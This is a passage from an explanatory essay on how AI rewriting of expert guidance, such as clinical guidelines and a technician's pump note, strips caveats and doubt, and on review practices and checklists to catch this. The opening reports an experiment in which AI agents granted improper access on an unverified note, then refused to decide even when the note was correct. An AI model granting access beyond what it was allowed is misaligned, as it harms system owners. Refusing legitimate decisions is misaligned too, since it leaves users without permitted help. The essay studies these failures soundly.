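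Putting the doubt inside the sentence worked better. In a related test, flat statements led to improper access in 81 per cent of cases. When the note said that the user was "probably" an administrator, the two Claude models never granted access, and the others did so in 24 to 40 per cent of cases. But most of the models treated "reportedly" much like a flat statement.

When Kwon gave the agents a stronger warning, telling them not to trust the note, they stopped granting improper access but also refused to decide even when the note was correct. Giving them a reliable staff directory to check solved both problems for the three models tested. These were agents in an artificial setting, so people may respond differently. Still, the experiment is a reason to keep "usually" in the technician's sentence even if a field also records it.

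Clinical guidelines already mark a recommendation's strength twice, in the verb and with a symbol. *The Guideline Language and Format Instrument (GLAFI)* recommends verbs that match a recommendation's strength, and consistent letters, numbers or symbols for both its strength and the quality of its evidence. If an edit changes "we suggest" to "we recommend" but leaves the symbol for a weak recommendation, a program or a careful reader can detect the contradiction.

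### What computer-readable guidelines lose

Health informaticians have turned guidelines into rules that hospital software can run. *Solving pain points in guideline development and implementation using human‐centered design* describes four levels: a narrative guideline, a flow diagram or decision tree, a coded specification, and a working program. Each rewrite from one level to the next leaves less room for loose wording.

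The process can protect scope conditions well. According to *Automated Monitoring of Adherence to Evidenced-Based Clinical Guideline Recommendations*, panels normally define each clinical question by its patients, intervention, comparison and outcomes. The system can therefore store "who this applies to" separately from "what to do". A condition such as "on the older pumps" would determine whether the rule ran, so nobody could skip it.

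Doubt fits less well into a monitoring system, which has to check whether staff carried out a recommendation for a particular patient and needs that recommendation to be complete and unambiguous. Software that records only whether a patient received the recommended drug would count a doctor's proper decision against a weak recommendation as a departure from the guideline.

Language models can now do some of this conversion. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* reports that a system performed better on one British guideline than on another, probably in part because their language differed. The system may omit or mistranslate recommendations that are vague or inconsistently phrased, and the researchers suggest using those failures to find unclear passages in draft guidelines. That would help where the panel had been careless, but some recommendations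 are vague on purpose, to leave room for judgment, and a panel cannot tell from a conversion error which kind it has found.

*Development of computable guidelines*, an extension of a widely used checklist for guideline writers, recommends drafting the narrative and computer-readable versions in parallel, so that problems found in one can be used to improve the other. *Enhancing narrative clinical guidance with computer-readable artifacts* (Shivers, Amlung and colleagues, 2021) worked with World Health Organization recommendations and concluded that authors need expertise in the subject and that clinicians must validate the result before use. Computer-readable guidance therefore still takes experts' time.

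Trials of structured formats have mostly studied readers. In *Multilayered and digitally structured presentation formats of trustworthy recommendations*, researchers randomly assigned physicians at a lecture to see either a standard recommendation or one with its details arranged in layers, then tested their understanding. A trial like this can show whether separate fields help doctors, but because no AI edited either version, it can't show whether those fields help caveats survive an AI edit.

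### Whether people catch changes in fluent text

Kaliutau recommends keeping the original wording next to the edited sentence wherever the exact claim matters. The reviewer can then look for a situation that the source allows and the rewrite rules out. For example, a true value of 1.49 percent fits "roughly 1.5 percent" but not "exactly 1.5 percent". The reviewer can see that the claim has changed without knowing the true value.

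Comparing an edit with the original makes review easier, but reviewers may still disagree about what changed. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026), four language researchers judged 282 scientific claims that a model had rewritten or inserted a word into. They considered 82 per cent consistent with the originals. They agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon but often disagreed about which claims had changed. Their agreement score was only 0.25, where 1 is perfect, although it was 0.71 on a measure designed for cases where most judgments fall into one category. The pharmacists who compared GPT-4's drug guides with the originals also missed much of what their colleagues found.

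People may check smooth text less carefully. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) reports an experiment in which people revised research abstracts written by humans or by AI. They made substantially fewer edits to the AI abstracts and, when they weren't told the source, were more confident in their edits. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to qualities of the text, such as readability, rather than to beliefs about AI. People with doctorates were an exception and made more edits to the AI abstracts. Fewer edits can be reasonable if a text needs less work, and edit counts don't show whether anyone missed an error.

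Medical notes give more direct evidence that human checking works. *For the record*, a review of research on AI note-taking in health care, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. In a simulation, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. But a missing condition leaves a sentence that still reads well, unlike a misheard word, which often looks wrong. According to the review, omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice something that is not there.

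*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports six omissions and one invention in 50 AI drafts. The invention was a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians worked from that draft, and all but the least experienced removed the error. For the six omissions, 58 per cent of the notes that physicians had written without AI left out the same item. The researchers conclude that the missing items probably mattered little. The figure could also mean that doctors and models overlook the same things, in which case a doctor's review would not help much.

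### Returning the draft to a named expert

Unlike any other reviewer, the person who supplied the advice can compare the draft with her memory of the work as well as with her note. Only Kennedy could see that a model had given his story about the envelope too much weight. The contributor's review is also the only safeguard here that can recover something she never wrote, if the edited version prompts her to add it. However, it takes a few minutes of her time for each draft, and she may have left the company.

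The technician might not catch every error in the AI's edit. The less experienced writers in Mircea's study missed nearly all the errors in GPT-4o's versions of their own wishes. With a side-by-side view that marks the deleted words, she would at least not have to remember that she wrote "usually". Asking her a specific question, such as whether the advice also applies to newer pumps, might work better than asking whether the page looks right, but nobody has compared the two on workplace guidance.

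A name on the finished page makes someone responsible for it and tells readers whom to ask, as the names on Eureka's tips did for Xerox technicians. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many journals follow, also holds authors responsible for the accuracy of what an AI tool produces. Authors must disclose which tool they used and why, and may not list an AI as an author. The committee warns that AI output can sound authoritative while being incorrect or incomplete. However, a signature doesn't prove that the signer compared the edited version with the original.

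### What official principles require

The Guidelines International Network (GIN), an association of organisations that produce health guidelines, has published the most detailed rules. Its *Principles for Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Health Guideline Enterprise* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2025) sets out eight principles: transparency, preplanning, additionality, credibility, ethics, accountability, compliance and evaluation. Additionality means AI should bring some gain over working without it. Accountability means people direct the use of AI and answer for the results.

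Marques‐Cruz, Sousa‐Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *GIN‐McMaster Guideline Development Checklist Extension for Integrating Artificial Intelligence*, turned the principles into 49 practical items. They first asked ChatGPT for suggestions and discarded 117 of its 149 as irrelevant or repetitive. Thirteen items stayed as ChatGPT had written them, and people added 17 that it had missed.

Two of the 49 items deal with the wording of recommendations, and both are about documenting the panel's use of AI in drafting that wording and adapting it for different readers. Another item is an expert review of AI output for "accuracy, relevance, and completeness", which could cover a missing caveat. But no item covers checking whether a rewrite has changed a recommendation's strength, dropped a condition or removed a doubt. The only example given for drafting is "precise and unambiguous language", and a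 model could follow that by making a tentative sentence firm. The group has tried the checklist on one guideline, which was mostly finished by then, so the checklist's effect on quality is unknown.

Other bodies have written about AI more generally. NICE, which produces guidance for the health service in England, is developing a framework for the use of AI in evidence. Its current position statement covers AI in the evidence that NICE evaluates, not in the wording of its guidance. The World Health Organization (WHO) updated its rules for staff who use AI tools. *Responsible AI @ WHO* (Pujari, 2026) presents the update as a response to risks such as data exposure, misinformation and bias. The additional chapters of the WHO handbook for guideline writers include one on strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence but none on AI.

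At a 2026 workshop in Australia, about 70 guideline developers, researchers and others wanted teams to treat AI output as a draft that needs full review, verification and sign-off, according to *AI in Guidelines*, a summary from the National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC). The risks they listed included invented content and inaccuracies. Outside medicine, IAIA's *Principles for Use of AI in IA*, written for specialists who assess the likely impacts of projects, similarly holds people fully accountable for AI's part in the work, including its accuracy and conclusions.

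A reviewer who took these duties seriously might well check whether an edit had removed expressions of uncertainty, but the documents leave that choice to the reviewer. Adding Kaliutau's seven checks to the GIN list would take little effort, but panels would still need to learn how many good edits the checks reject.

### The checklist applied to the pump note

The technician's note and the manual's version are short enough to check by hand.

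| Check | Technician's note | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | Wait before trusting the pressure, and longer if the line has been opened | No purpose for the wait and no exception; adds a repair |
| Qualifications | "about ten minutes"; "I have been wrong" | Both gone |
| Negation | None | None |
| Possibility or necessity | "I suspect the seal" | "replace the seal" |
| Frequency | "usually" | Every time |
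| Scope | "the older pumps" | Every pump |
| Cause | The seal may be to blame | The seal is to blame |

The manual fails every check except negation. It also fails the test of whether a rewrite rules out a situation that the source allows. Under the technician's note, a pump can have wavering pressure and a sound seal, but a newcomer following the manual would replace the seal anyway.

A version that keeps her commitments is still brief:

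> On the older pumps, usually wait about 10 minutes before relying on the pressure reading. Wait longer if the line has been opened. If the pressure fluctuates, suspect the seal, but it is not always the cause.

This is about as long as her note and more than three times as long as the manual's version. It reads like a manual, and a newcomer who follows it knows to consider other causes before ordering a seal.

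The checklist does not reveal that the rationale and the extra waiting time after opening the line are missing, because both texts omit them. The empty "Reason" field would reveal the missing rationale. If a model filled that field with a plausible explanation, the addition would fail the checklist, as it should until somebody had asked the technician whether it was true.
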